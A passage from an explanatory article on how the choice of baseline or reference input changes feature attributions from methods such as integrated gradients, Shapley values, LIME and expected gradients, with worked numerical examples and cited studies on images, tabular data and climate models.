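# Baseline and reference dependence in attribution methods

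## What an attribution is measured against

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input, called a feature, contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. A feature may be a pixel, an image patch, a word, a table column, or an activation, which is a number that a network computes on the way to its output. For a model that scores loan applicants, the features might be income, age and existing debt. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) connect the demand for such scores to the spread of models into credit scoring, underwriting and medical diagnosis, where regulators and the people affected want to know why a model made a given prediction.

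There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). They trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see. One of these choices is the baseline, the case a method compares the input with.

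### Compared with what?

Even in a linear model, an input's attribution depends on what the input is compared with. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. For someone who puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. Compared with investing nothing, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. If the person had committed the $100,000 long ago and was only deciding about the other $1,000, the sensible comparison would be with someone who holds the first investment alone. By that comparison, the first investment contributed nothing and the second still contributed $10,000, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

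The model's slopes, 1.05 and 10, rank the two investments in the opposite order from the first set of scores. Slopes serve a different purpose, deciding where the next dollar should go, and in this model they are the same even for someone who has invested nothing.

People explain ordinary events by contrast too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that human explanations have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes a similar point, that anyone who blames a cause has in mind, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. In conversation, Q is usually clear from context, but a heatmap comes with no such context unless somebody writes it down.

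The *reference*, written x′, plays the role of Q in an attribution. Many papers call it the baseline. Let x be the input, with d features x₁ to x_d, and let f be the single output to be explained, such as the score for the class "dog". The reference is another input of the same form as x. It may be all zeros (a black image, if zero means black), the average of the data, or a blurred copy of x. It may also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the method averages over them.

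### Keeping some features and filling the rest

A direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and run the model again, but most models cannot run on part of an input. An image classifier needs a value at every pixel, and a loan model needs a number in every column. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all require some convention for simulating a missing feature.

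That convention is the *completion operator*, or fill rule, written C(x, S). Here S is the set of features to keep. The operator copies the values of x for the features in S, supplies values for all the others, and returns a complete input. With a single reference the rule is short:

feature i of C(x, S) = xᵢ if i is in S, and x′ᵢ if it is not.

Keeping every feature returns x, and keeping none returns x′. Merrick and Taly call the result a composite input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls the same kind of object a "baseline function". This function takes the set of features to replace instead of the set to keep, and may replace them by inpainting or by adding noise.

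Running the model on the completed input gives the *value function*:

v(S) = f(C(x, S)).

If the fill rule draws its values at random, v(S) is the average output over the draws. For d features there are 2ᵈ possible sets S, so v can be written as a table with 2ᵈ entries. Many attribution methods differ only in the arithmetic they apply to that table. The model affects their results only through the entries, and every entry except the one for the full set depends on how C fills in the missing features.

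Covert and colleagues find that methods fill in missing features with zeros, a fixed default such as grey, neighbouring pixel values extended across the gap, blur, or the output of a generative model. Other methods draw the missing values from the data, either regardless of the kept features (marginal fill) or given the kept features (conditional fill). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, rank three of these options by how strongly the data distribution affects the explanation, from a single reference (least) to marginal fill to conditional fill (most).

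Blurring fits the definition of feature removal poorly. After a feature is removed, the completed input should no longer depend on that feature's value, but a blurred patch still depends on its original pixels. Covert and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is so large and smooth that blurring fails to remove it.

### Three ways to turn outputs into scores

*Occlusion* is the simplest. Run the model on x, remove one feature, run it again and subtract:

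φᵢ = f(x) − f(C(x, all features except i)).

φᵢ denotes the score of feature i. In the original version of occlusion for images, a grey square slides across the picture, and the score of each position is the drop in the model's output. Occlusion needs only one extra run of the model per feature, but it tests each feature only while all the others are in place.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players of a game. For attributions the steps are these. Start with no features kept. Add the features of x one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Grouping the orders by which features came before i gives the usual formula:

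φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change when i joins the features in S. An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ entries of the table. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice programs sample some of the orders.

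*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the jumps by a gradual change. Move all features together along the straight line from x′ to x. At each point on the line compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each feature. Average the gradients of feature i along the line and multiply by the distance that feature i has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

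α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. They also explain why the gradient at x alone is not enough. In their example, a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient is zero at the input 2, although the output there is 1 higher than at the reference 0. The average gradient along the whole line is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

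Even with the reference fixed, these formulas can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, whose output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the reference to the input, so only its gradient is nonzero. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature is added second in half of the possible orders. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients to the Shapley value here is somewhat subjective.

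The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff that meets four reasonable conditions, and its users often cite this theorem to defend it. The theorem takes the table v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that there are many ways to build v for the same prediction, that these give very different scores, and that the uniqueness result therefore settles little. That seems right, because most of the disagreement comes from how v is built.

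### Where a reference can hide

Some methods have no setting called "reference", and a user can run them without ever choosing one.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random groups of features, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. Each feature's score is its weight in that linear model. For images, the features are superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), and switching one off means painting it grey. The reference is therefore a grey image, an assumption that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists.

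Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at x. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method has an implicit reference. If the model is close to linear, the sum of the products approximates f(x) − f(0), so the comparison is with an input of all zeros. Many pipelines first subtract the mean from every feature, which makes the average input the reference. A routine preprocessing step can therefore change an explanation unintentionally. Higgs and colleagues worked with a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable chaotic system often used as a toy model of weather. In its raw coordinates, the system never reaches the all-zero state.

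They also measured how much multiplying by the input matters. On the same system, signed gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from gradient-times-input and related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02), so a model's sensitivity to its inputs is a poor substitute for their contributions.

### Completeness, and why it needs a reference

If the scores are to divide something up, they should add up to it. *Completeness* is the property that they add up to the change in output between the reference and the input:

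φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

This property is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation-to-delta. The Shapley value has it because, whatever order the features are added in, the changes in v sum to v of the full set minus v of the empty set. When the fill rule averages over many references, the average output at those references replaces f(x′). Integrated gradients has it by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating a function's slope along a line gives the difference between its values at the two ends. Occlusion does not generally have it. In the example of the minimum, its scores add up to 2, while the output changed by 1.

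Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the two answers for the minimum both satisfy completeness but divide the total differently. The total also depends on the baseline x′.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof that no method can make its scores add up to f(x), with no reference subtracted, for every model while also giving zero to features that have no effect. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every score must be zero and the scores cannot add up to 5. The same contradiction arises for any other nonzero constant. Subtracting a reference removes it, because the scores must then add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 5 − 5 = 0.

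The proof is almost trivial, but there are three ways one might try to get around it. The first is to drop the requirement about features without effect and share the 5 among them, but then the scores give credit to features the model doesn't use. The second is to set the 5 aside as a separate offset, so that f(x) equals the offset plus the scores. Merrick and Taly write attributions this way, but their offset is the output at a reference or an average output, so the attribution still depends on a comparison. The third is to consider only models whose output is zero at some chosen input x′. The scores can then add up to f(x), but only because f(x′) is 0.

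That last case is common in practice. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, aims to make the scores add up to f(x). Ancona and colleagues prove that one widely used variant gives the same scores as a method with an explicit all-zero reference, provided that the network has no additive constants and its activation functions return zero at zero. Such a network returns zero for an all-zero input. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users of integrated gradients to pick a reference at which the output is near zero, so that they can read the scores as dividing up the prediction and ignore the reference. The arithmetic is sound, but readers can easily forget that a different reference with an output near zero could divide the same prediction differently.

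### A small model, and three choices

A model with two features is enough to follow most of what comes later:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂, at the input (2, 1).

The three terms are 2, 3 and 2, so the output is 7. Fumagalli and colleagues use a function of this form, a linear part plus a product, to show how fill rules differ. This model is harder to explain than the two investments because the product creates an *interaction term*, a part of the change in output that arises only when both features change together. Nothing in the model determines which feature should get the credit for that part.

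With a single reference (r₁, r₂), the table v has four entries:

| Features kept | Completed input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | (2, 1) | 7 |
| only x₁ | (2, r₂) | 2 + 5·r₂ |
| only x₂ | (r₁, 1) | 3 + 2·r₁ |
| neither | (r₁, r₂) | r₁ + 3·r₂ + r₁·r₂ |

Only the 7 does not depend on r₁ and r₂. The scores depend on the values chosen for r₁ and r₂, which are called the *reference*.

The *fill rule* determines whether the reference values are a fixed pair of numbers. Marginal fill draws r₂ from the data regardless of x₁. Conditional fill draws it only from cases where x₁ is 2. If the two features tend to rise and fall together, the second feature's average in those cases differs from its average across all the data.

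The choice of *segmentation*, the division of the input into features, determines how many rows the table has. If x₁ and x₂ are treated as a single unit, only the first and last rows remain, and there is no interaction left to divide. In loan data, the columns usually determine the features. A photograph has no natural division into features. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one image with grey squares of different sizes, the heatmap centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

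## How one reference input changes the scores

The reference x′ appears twice in the formula for integrated gradients. It sets the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the change in feature i from the reference to the input, and the start of the line along which the method averages the gradient. The small model from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 1), is simple enough to show each effect separately.

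The slope of the output with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is 3 + x₁. Both slopes change at a constant rate along a straight line, so their average over the line is their value at the midpoint. For a reference (r₁, r₂) this gives

φ₁ = (2 − r₁) × (1 + (1 + r₂)/2)

φ₂ = (1 − r₂) × (3 + (2 + r₁)/2).

The Shapley value with the same single reference gives the same two numbers. It adds x₁ once with x₂ at r₂ and once with x₂ at 1, and the average of the two slopes is again the slope at the midpoint. The two methods happen to give the same scores for a product of two features, but they gave different scores for the minimum of two numbers. Higgs and colleagues note that the scores are guaranteed to match only for additive models, in which features do not interact.

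| Reference | Output there | Distances travelled by x₁ and x₂ | Average slopes | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 2 and −1 | 2.5 and 4 | 5 and −4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 4.5 | 2 and 0 | 2 |

Completeness holds in every row, since the scores sum to 7 − 0, 7 − 6 and 7 − 5. With (0, 0) as the reference, x₂ scores higher than x₁. Against (0, 2), x₁ scores higher and x₂ has a negative score. Against (1, 1), x₂ scores zero, although its slope along that line is more than twice that of x₁.

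The first two rows show the two effects separately. The average slope of x₂ is 4 in both, so its score changes sign only because x₂ now decreases, from 2 to 1. The reference value of x₁ is 0 in both rows and x₁ moves the same distance, but its score rises from 3 to 5 because the line now runs through larger values of x₂, where x₁ has a steeper slope. The reference value of one feature has changed the score of another because the two features interact. That cannot happen in a linear model such as the one for the two investments, where the slopes are the same everywhere and the reference input affects only the distances.

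### Features that sit at the reference value

Integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any feature whose value equals its reference value, however the model uses that feature. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe the method as "blind" to the colour of its reference. When they used a black reference with the image classifier Inception V4, the heatmap for a correctly classified killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. Changing the reference to another constant colour moves the gap to the pixels of that colour, even where they are part of the main object.

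In their other example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a recorded level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero reference, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's high risk score, because its difference from the reference is 0.

A reference is supposed to give missing features no credit, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge. But the reference has to be an ordinary input, which creates an ambiguity that Ancona and colleagues describe. A real value can happen to equal the placeholder for a missing one, and the calculation then treats them the same way. For example, a black pixel on a whale has the same value as a black pixel that marks missing information.

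Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, which puts an all-zero reference halfway between the two. With that reference, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of one image of a 0. This may well be sensible, since an empty middle is good evidence for a 0. But if the reference had been the background value, those pixels would all have scored zero.

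Sturmfels and colleagues looked at four references that avoid a single fixed colour, and each brings a preference of its own.

The *maximum-distance* reference sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its actual value, so no pixel can equal its reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel differs from its reference by 0.5 and a black or white pixel by 1, so black and white pixels get up to twice the weight of mid-grey ones. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this reference represents a lack of information poorly because it contains a lot of information about the original image.

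A blurred copy of the input is closer to what people usually mean by missing detail. Each reference pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours has nearly the same value in the reference and the input. The scores therefore favour edges and fine texture over large even areas.

The *uniform* reference is an image of random pixels, drawn evenly from the permitted range. It doesn't inherently favor edges, but where a random pixel is close to the real one, that pixel's score drops to almost zero, which leaves speckle in the heatmap. The random values are also farther, on average, from black and white pixels (a distance of 0.5) than from mid-grey ones (0.25).

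The *Gaussian* reference adds random noise to the input. The typical distance between input and reference is then about the same for every colour, except near the ends of the range, where the noise is cut off. With little noise, the reference still shows the object, so there may be little change in output to divide among the pixels. With a lot of noise, it turns into the uniform reference. Both random references improve when the method averages over many draws, as in expected gradients.

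Sturmfels and colleagues did not say which baseline was best. Their heatmaps plot absolute values, so they cannot show a change of sign like the one in the small model. A pixel whose score went from 4 to −4 would look the same in both pictures.

### Where the method reads the gradients

The reference also affects which part of the line from reference to input contributes most of the score, though this is harder to see in a heatmap. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the classifier's output for the correct class along this line. The output rose steeply near the reference and then flattened, so most of the total score came from gradients close to the start, where the image is still mostly reference.

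Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of a line from an all-zero reference to the input can lie outside the data, where training did not constrain the gradients. A score that comes mainly from that part of the line depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

One response is to change the path. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, proposed Blur Integrated Gradients, which begins with a version of the input so blurred that it carries no information and then removes the blur step by step. If L(α) is the image at blur strength α, the score of a pixel is

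φ = ∫ (∂f/∂L) × (∂L/∂α) dα, running from the strongest blur down to none.

On a straight line each pixel changes at a constant rate, so the factor (x − x′) can stand outside the integral. Here each pixel's rate of change, ∂L/∂α, varies along the path, so it has to stay inside.

The method changes both the endpoint and the path. To see the effect of the path alone, we can compare it with ordinary integrated gradients starting from the same heavily blurred image. The straight path of ordinary integrated gradients includes all the fine detail faintly from the first step, while the blur path brings in coarse shapes first and fine detail last. Xu and colleagues used this ordering to find the scale at which a classifier recognises an object. Most of the score for a steel arch bridge built up while the image was still quite blurred, but most of the score for a Maltese dog built up only as the last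 blur disappeared.

They argue on theoretical grounds that a path should destroy information without creating any. Blurring the input never adds a new light or dark spot, but moving from it in a straight line towards random noise does. In their example, a photograph of a starfish, integrated gradients with a random reference highlights places outside the relevant region. They attribute such artefacts to the path.

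The method still needs a baseline, although they present it as removing that need. It removes the choice between black, white and noise, but the most blurred image is still a reference. The scores add up approximately to f(x) minus the output at that image, and somebody has to choose the maximum blur strength.

The blur path's measured gains are modest. To test whether the path looked natural, Xu and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the network gave before it settled on the right one. In a tree of word meanings, that label was on average 8.59 steps from the right one on the blur path and 9.17 steps on the path from a random image. They also compared the scores on 9,684 ImageNet photographs with boxes that people had drawn around the object. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.738 for the blur path, 0.710 for a black reference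 and 0.729 for the average of a black and a white one. On 141 retina scans, this measure differed little between the methods, and the blur path had the lowest F1, another measure of overlap (0.293, against 0.307 for black and 0.344 for random references). Overlap with a human annotation is also weak evidence about what a network uses, because the network may rely on something outside the box.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their blur path method is biased towards shape, and they describe integrated gradients as biased towards colour. For a photograph of a baboon, a black reference emphasised the light parts of the animal. A greyscale copy, which differs from the input only in colour, emphasised the pink face and rear when used as the reference. The blur path emphasised the outline of the head and limbs.

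The choice of path also affects which reference scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three paths with three references on 500 ImageNet images, using DiffID, an insertion score minus a deletion score, where higher is better.

| Path | Zero reference | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
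| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The straight-line path scored best with the blurred copy as its reference, the guided path with the average colour, and the spectral path with zero. A reference that suits one path may therefore not suit another. The spectral path's benchmark score also varied least across references, but its heatmaps may still have changed, because two quite different heatmaps can get the same score.

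### Shifting the input by a constant

Suppose someone changes the small model to take x₂ − 2 instead of x₂, and adjusts the formula so that every output stays the same. The input (2, 1) becomes (2, −1). An all-zero reference now corresponds to the original input (0, 2), so the scores change from (3, 4) to (5, −4).

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a three-layer neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with pixel values from −1 to 0. The first layer of the original network computes w·x + b. If every input shifts by m, subtracting w·m from b cancels the shift exactly, so everything after that step is the same. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and accuracy (98.3%).

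Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference, and the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that implicitly uses zero as its reference all gave different heatmaps. Zero is the black background in the first encoding and the white pen stroke in the second, so the all-zero reference changed from an all-black image to an all-white one. Integrated gradients did give identical heatmaps when the reference was the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the encoding.

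They then shifted the images by a pattern instead of a single number. When the pattern was a checkered box, the box appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps for every reference they tried, including the lowest pixel value. In another test, they computed the shift that would make gradient-times-input produce a drawing of a cat for one particular digit, and limited it to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps for that digit then showed a cat. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected.

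Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such methods are unreliable unless they satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that a change in input encoding that doesn't affect the model's output should not change the explanation. Their experiments show that a default reference can mislead badly, and that someone could cause this deliberately. They are weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself. The lowest pixel value is one number for the whole image, while the checkered box differs from pixel to pixel, so the two networks again had references that represented different pictures. If the reference had been shifted by the same pattern as the images, the scores would not have changed.

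A zero baseline is a black image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a mid-grey image if they run from −1 to 1. Readers therefore need to know how a paper preprocesses its images to interpret the term "zero baseline".

### Tables of data

Tabular data raises a similar problem, since each column has its own units and often no natural zero. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a categorical variable coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3. Code 0 is a category like the others, not a missing value. But with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives a person in category 0 a score of zero for that column, and multiplies the average slope by three for a person in category 3.

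They tested six kinds of reference on five data sets. The smallest covered 1,993 US communities and had 100 columns. The largest was a sample of 50,000 credit-card transactions with 30 columns, and the widest had 561 columns of motion-sensor readings. The other two covered spam e-mails and the records of criminal defendants. They ran four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value. To judge a set of scores, they replaced the highest-scoring columns with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 is a measure of accuracy suited to unequal class sizes. A steep fall means the model needed the replaced columns.

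All four methods were very sensitive to the reference. The uniform and maximum-distance references often did little better than a random control. A constant and a blurred row gave almost identical results and did well, as did Gaussian noise around the input and references drawn from the training data. No reference was best in every case, and on the credit-card data the choice made no difference.

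Haug and colleagues suggest that scores improve as the reference more closely follows the distribution of the data. A uniform draw picks each column separately and can produce a row unlike any real one, and the farthest possible row may be an outlier. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and it is plausible, partly because they had rescaled every continuous column to have mean zero, so a constant row of zeros would be the average case in those columns. The good result for a constant reference is therefore not evidence for using zeros on raw data.

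The uniform reference had done well in similar tests on images, so success on one kind of data does not carry over to another. It may not carry over between models for the same data either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve references on image classifiers and found that their effects depended on the network. On a benchmark labelled ISC, where higher is better, uniform noise scored higher than an all-zero reference on EVA-02 (0.618 against 0.591) but lower on ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489).

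### Choosing a reference so that signs can be read

In the small model, x₂ scores −4 against the reference (0, 2) because x₂ is below its reference value. The average slope is +4, so raising x₂ would raise the output, although a reader could easily take the negative score to mean the opposite.

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a serious problem for medicine. If a classifier separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, a doctor needs to know whether more volume points towards health or disease. Many studies show only absolute values, which leave out this direction and so hide the problem.

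They recommend a reference that lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half, and among the data, where the model has been trained. It should be the closest such point to the input. To find boundary points, they start at a real case and step towards random members of whichever class the model currently gives the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches one half.

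Using the closest boundary point as the reference helps because the shortest line from an input to a smooth boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the output's gradient at that point. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is therefore proportional to the gradient for every feature i, and their product is proportional to the gradient squared, which cannot be negative. As long as the gradients keep their signs on the way to the input, every score for the predicted class is positive or zero. A distant reference doesn't guarantee this, because the line from it to the input may cross the boundary a second time, and the average then mixes gradients from two unrelated stretches of the line.

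In tests with two and three features and with 2,500 simulated brain images, Morasso and colleagues found, as expected, that scores were all positive with the recommended reference and had mixed signs with references that were far away or outside the data. A sign that is always positive does not indicate direction, so they advise reading the two factors of the formula separately. The distance shows whether a feature is above or below its reference value, and the average gradient shows which way the model responds to it.

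That advice is sound for any reference, and it would have prevented the misreading of −4. But the recommended reference has a drawback that the tests do not show. The model's gradient determines where the closest point lies, so the scores are roughly proportional to the squared slopes. The two investments from the previous section have slopes of 1.05 and 10. Measured from the nearest point with a somewhat lower predicted capital, the first gets about 1% of the credit and the second 99%, however much money the person put into each. The scores then mostly describe what the model is sensitive to, and much less what this person's investments contributed. Morasso and colleagues list as their main limitation that all the tests used only synthetic data and integrated gradients.

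### A different reference asks a different question

The score of x₂ is 4 compared with (0, 0) and −4 compared with (0, 2). Defenders of these methods reply that both scores are correct because each is relative to a different reference input.

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on maps of yearly surface temperatures from a climate simulation. From one year's map, the network estimates the global temperature that greenhouse gases and other outside influences would produce without random year-to-year variation. For the simulated year 2022, it estimated 15.4 °C. They explained this estimate using four different reference inputs.

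| Reference map | Network's output there | Total to divide | Where the main scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | between 55° south and 55° north, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

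The Himalayas matter a lot in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not much in explaining why the world is warmer than freezing. These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Integrated gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference, so the reference mattered far more than the method in this case.

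The Lorenz-63 study by Higgs and colleagues also supports the reply. Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could apply each method's formula to them and compare the results with the network's scores. Gradient-times-input and its relatives, which measure from zero, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which measured from the average state, each came closest to their own physical counterparts. With one variant of relevance propagation left out, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with those of their own group's counterparts and 0.19 to 0.33 with those of the other group's. Signs agreed in at least 90% of cases in the first comparison and in 65% to 76% in the second. However, the reference was not the only difference between the groups, since gradient-times-input uses the gradient at the input alone and integrated gradients uses it along a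 line.

The reply is enough when the reader knows the reference case and wants to compare with it, and when the model can be trusted both at the reference and between the reference and the input. The three dated climate references meet these conditions, since they are states from the same simulations that supplied the training data, and a scientist can explain in a sentence why each comparison is interesting.

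The map of 0 °C everywhere is a more doubtful reference, both because no such map occurred in training and because zero degrees Celsius is a convention. If the temperatures had been in kelvin, an all-zero reference would have been 273 degrees colder, and the polar regions would have differed from it almost as much as the tropics. Mamalakis and colleagues read the heatmap as a sign that the network had learned about heat stored at low latitudes, but much of the pattern may only reflect that low latitudes are farther from 0 °C. The hypothetical patient raises the same difficulty, because no doctor would ask why the risk is high compared with someone whose blood sugar is zero, even though the question is well-formed.

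The reply mostly fails for images. People choose a black image, a blurred copy or random noise for the same purpose, to represent the absence of information, so someone who wants to know which pixels made the network answer "killer whale" gets several heatmaps for one question. Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers need only one neutral reference without any signal, because the classes already provide the comparison. But many images are neutral in this sense, and Morasso and colleagues note that neutral references can still lead to very different scores.

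The reply also assumes that readers know which question a heatmap answers. Mamalakis and colleagues report that studies in the geosciences typically did not discuss the reference. They ask researchers to state it and to use the same one for every method in a comparison. If the references differ, two methods that would otherwise agree can appear to conflict, and neither heatmap shows the reference used.

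## Averaging over many references and conditioning on the data

No single input makes a good reference for every purpose, so a common remedy is to use many references and average the scores. For integrated gradients the result is *expected gradients*, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes. The user chooses a distribution D of references, and the score of feature i is

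φᵢ = average, over references x′ drawn from D, of the integrated-gradients score of feature i with reference x′.

In practice, the program draws a reference and one random point on the line from that reference to the input. It multiplies each feature's gradient at that point by the feature's value in the input minus its value in the reference, then averages the products over a few hundred draws.

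SHAP, a widely used method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, can do the same for Shapley values. The user supplies a *background set*, usually a sample of rows from the training data. The program then uses marginal fill, copying the features outside a set S from each background row in turn and averaging the model's outputs. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts entries of the table v, so averaging the table over the rows first gives the same scores as computing scores against each row and then averaging them.

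We can illustrate averaging with the model from the earlier sections, x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂, at the input (2, 1), using a background set of two rows, (0, 0) and (2, 2).

| Reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Average over both rows | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Single reference at their midpoint, (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Completeness still holds, since the output is 7 and its average at the two rows is 6. But the score of −0.5 for x₂ averages a large positive score and a large negative one that nearly cancel, so it describes neither comparison. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell x₂ from a feature that hardly matters.

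A single-colour reference gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour, and averaging over many references fixes this. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner, and expected gradients with training images as references highlighted it. An all-black reference would have given the corner of every 0 a score of zero.

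The user now has to choose a distribution instead of a single point, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this merely postpones the problem. Independent random noise in every pixel, for example, ignores that neighbouring pixels usually look alike. They lean towards using the training data, because supervised learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution.

### The size and make-up of the background set

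In a linear model, a feature's averaged score is its slope times the difference between its value and its average in the background set. If the slope is 3 and the feature has a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard error is 0.3 with a random background set of 100 rows and almost 1 with 10 rows. Halving the error takes four times as many rows, and *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of draws.

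This noise may matter in practice. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) measured how much scores change when the input changes slightly. On three tabular data sets, the scores from expected gradients changed two to six times as much as those from integrated gradients with the average row as its reference. Sampling noise is a likely cause, since expected gradients draws its references at random.

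A larger sample of references does not help if it comes from the wrong population. In a linear model, a feature scores zero when its value equals the background average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average build, whose height and weight both score zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a rejected loan application against a reference with the applicant's own age. All the credit then goes to other features, which is useful because the applicant can get a diploma but cannot become younger. A company could use the same method to hide its model's reliance on age. If it chose background rows close in age to the explained cases, the score for age would shrink although the model had not changed. The rows could all be genuine, so an auditor needs to know how the company selected them.

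The attributions also depend on whether the reference rows are sampled intact or one column at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model x₁·x₂ and a data set in which half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Intact rows give an average output of 0.5, so the attributions sum to 0.5. Some versions draw each column separately, which also creates the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average output then falls to 0.25, and the attributions sum to 0.75.

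### Where correlation enters

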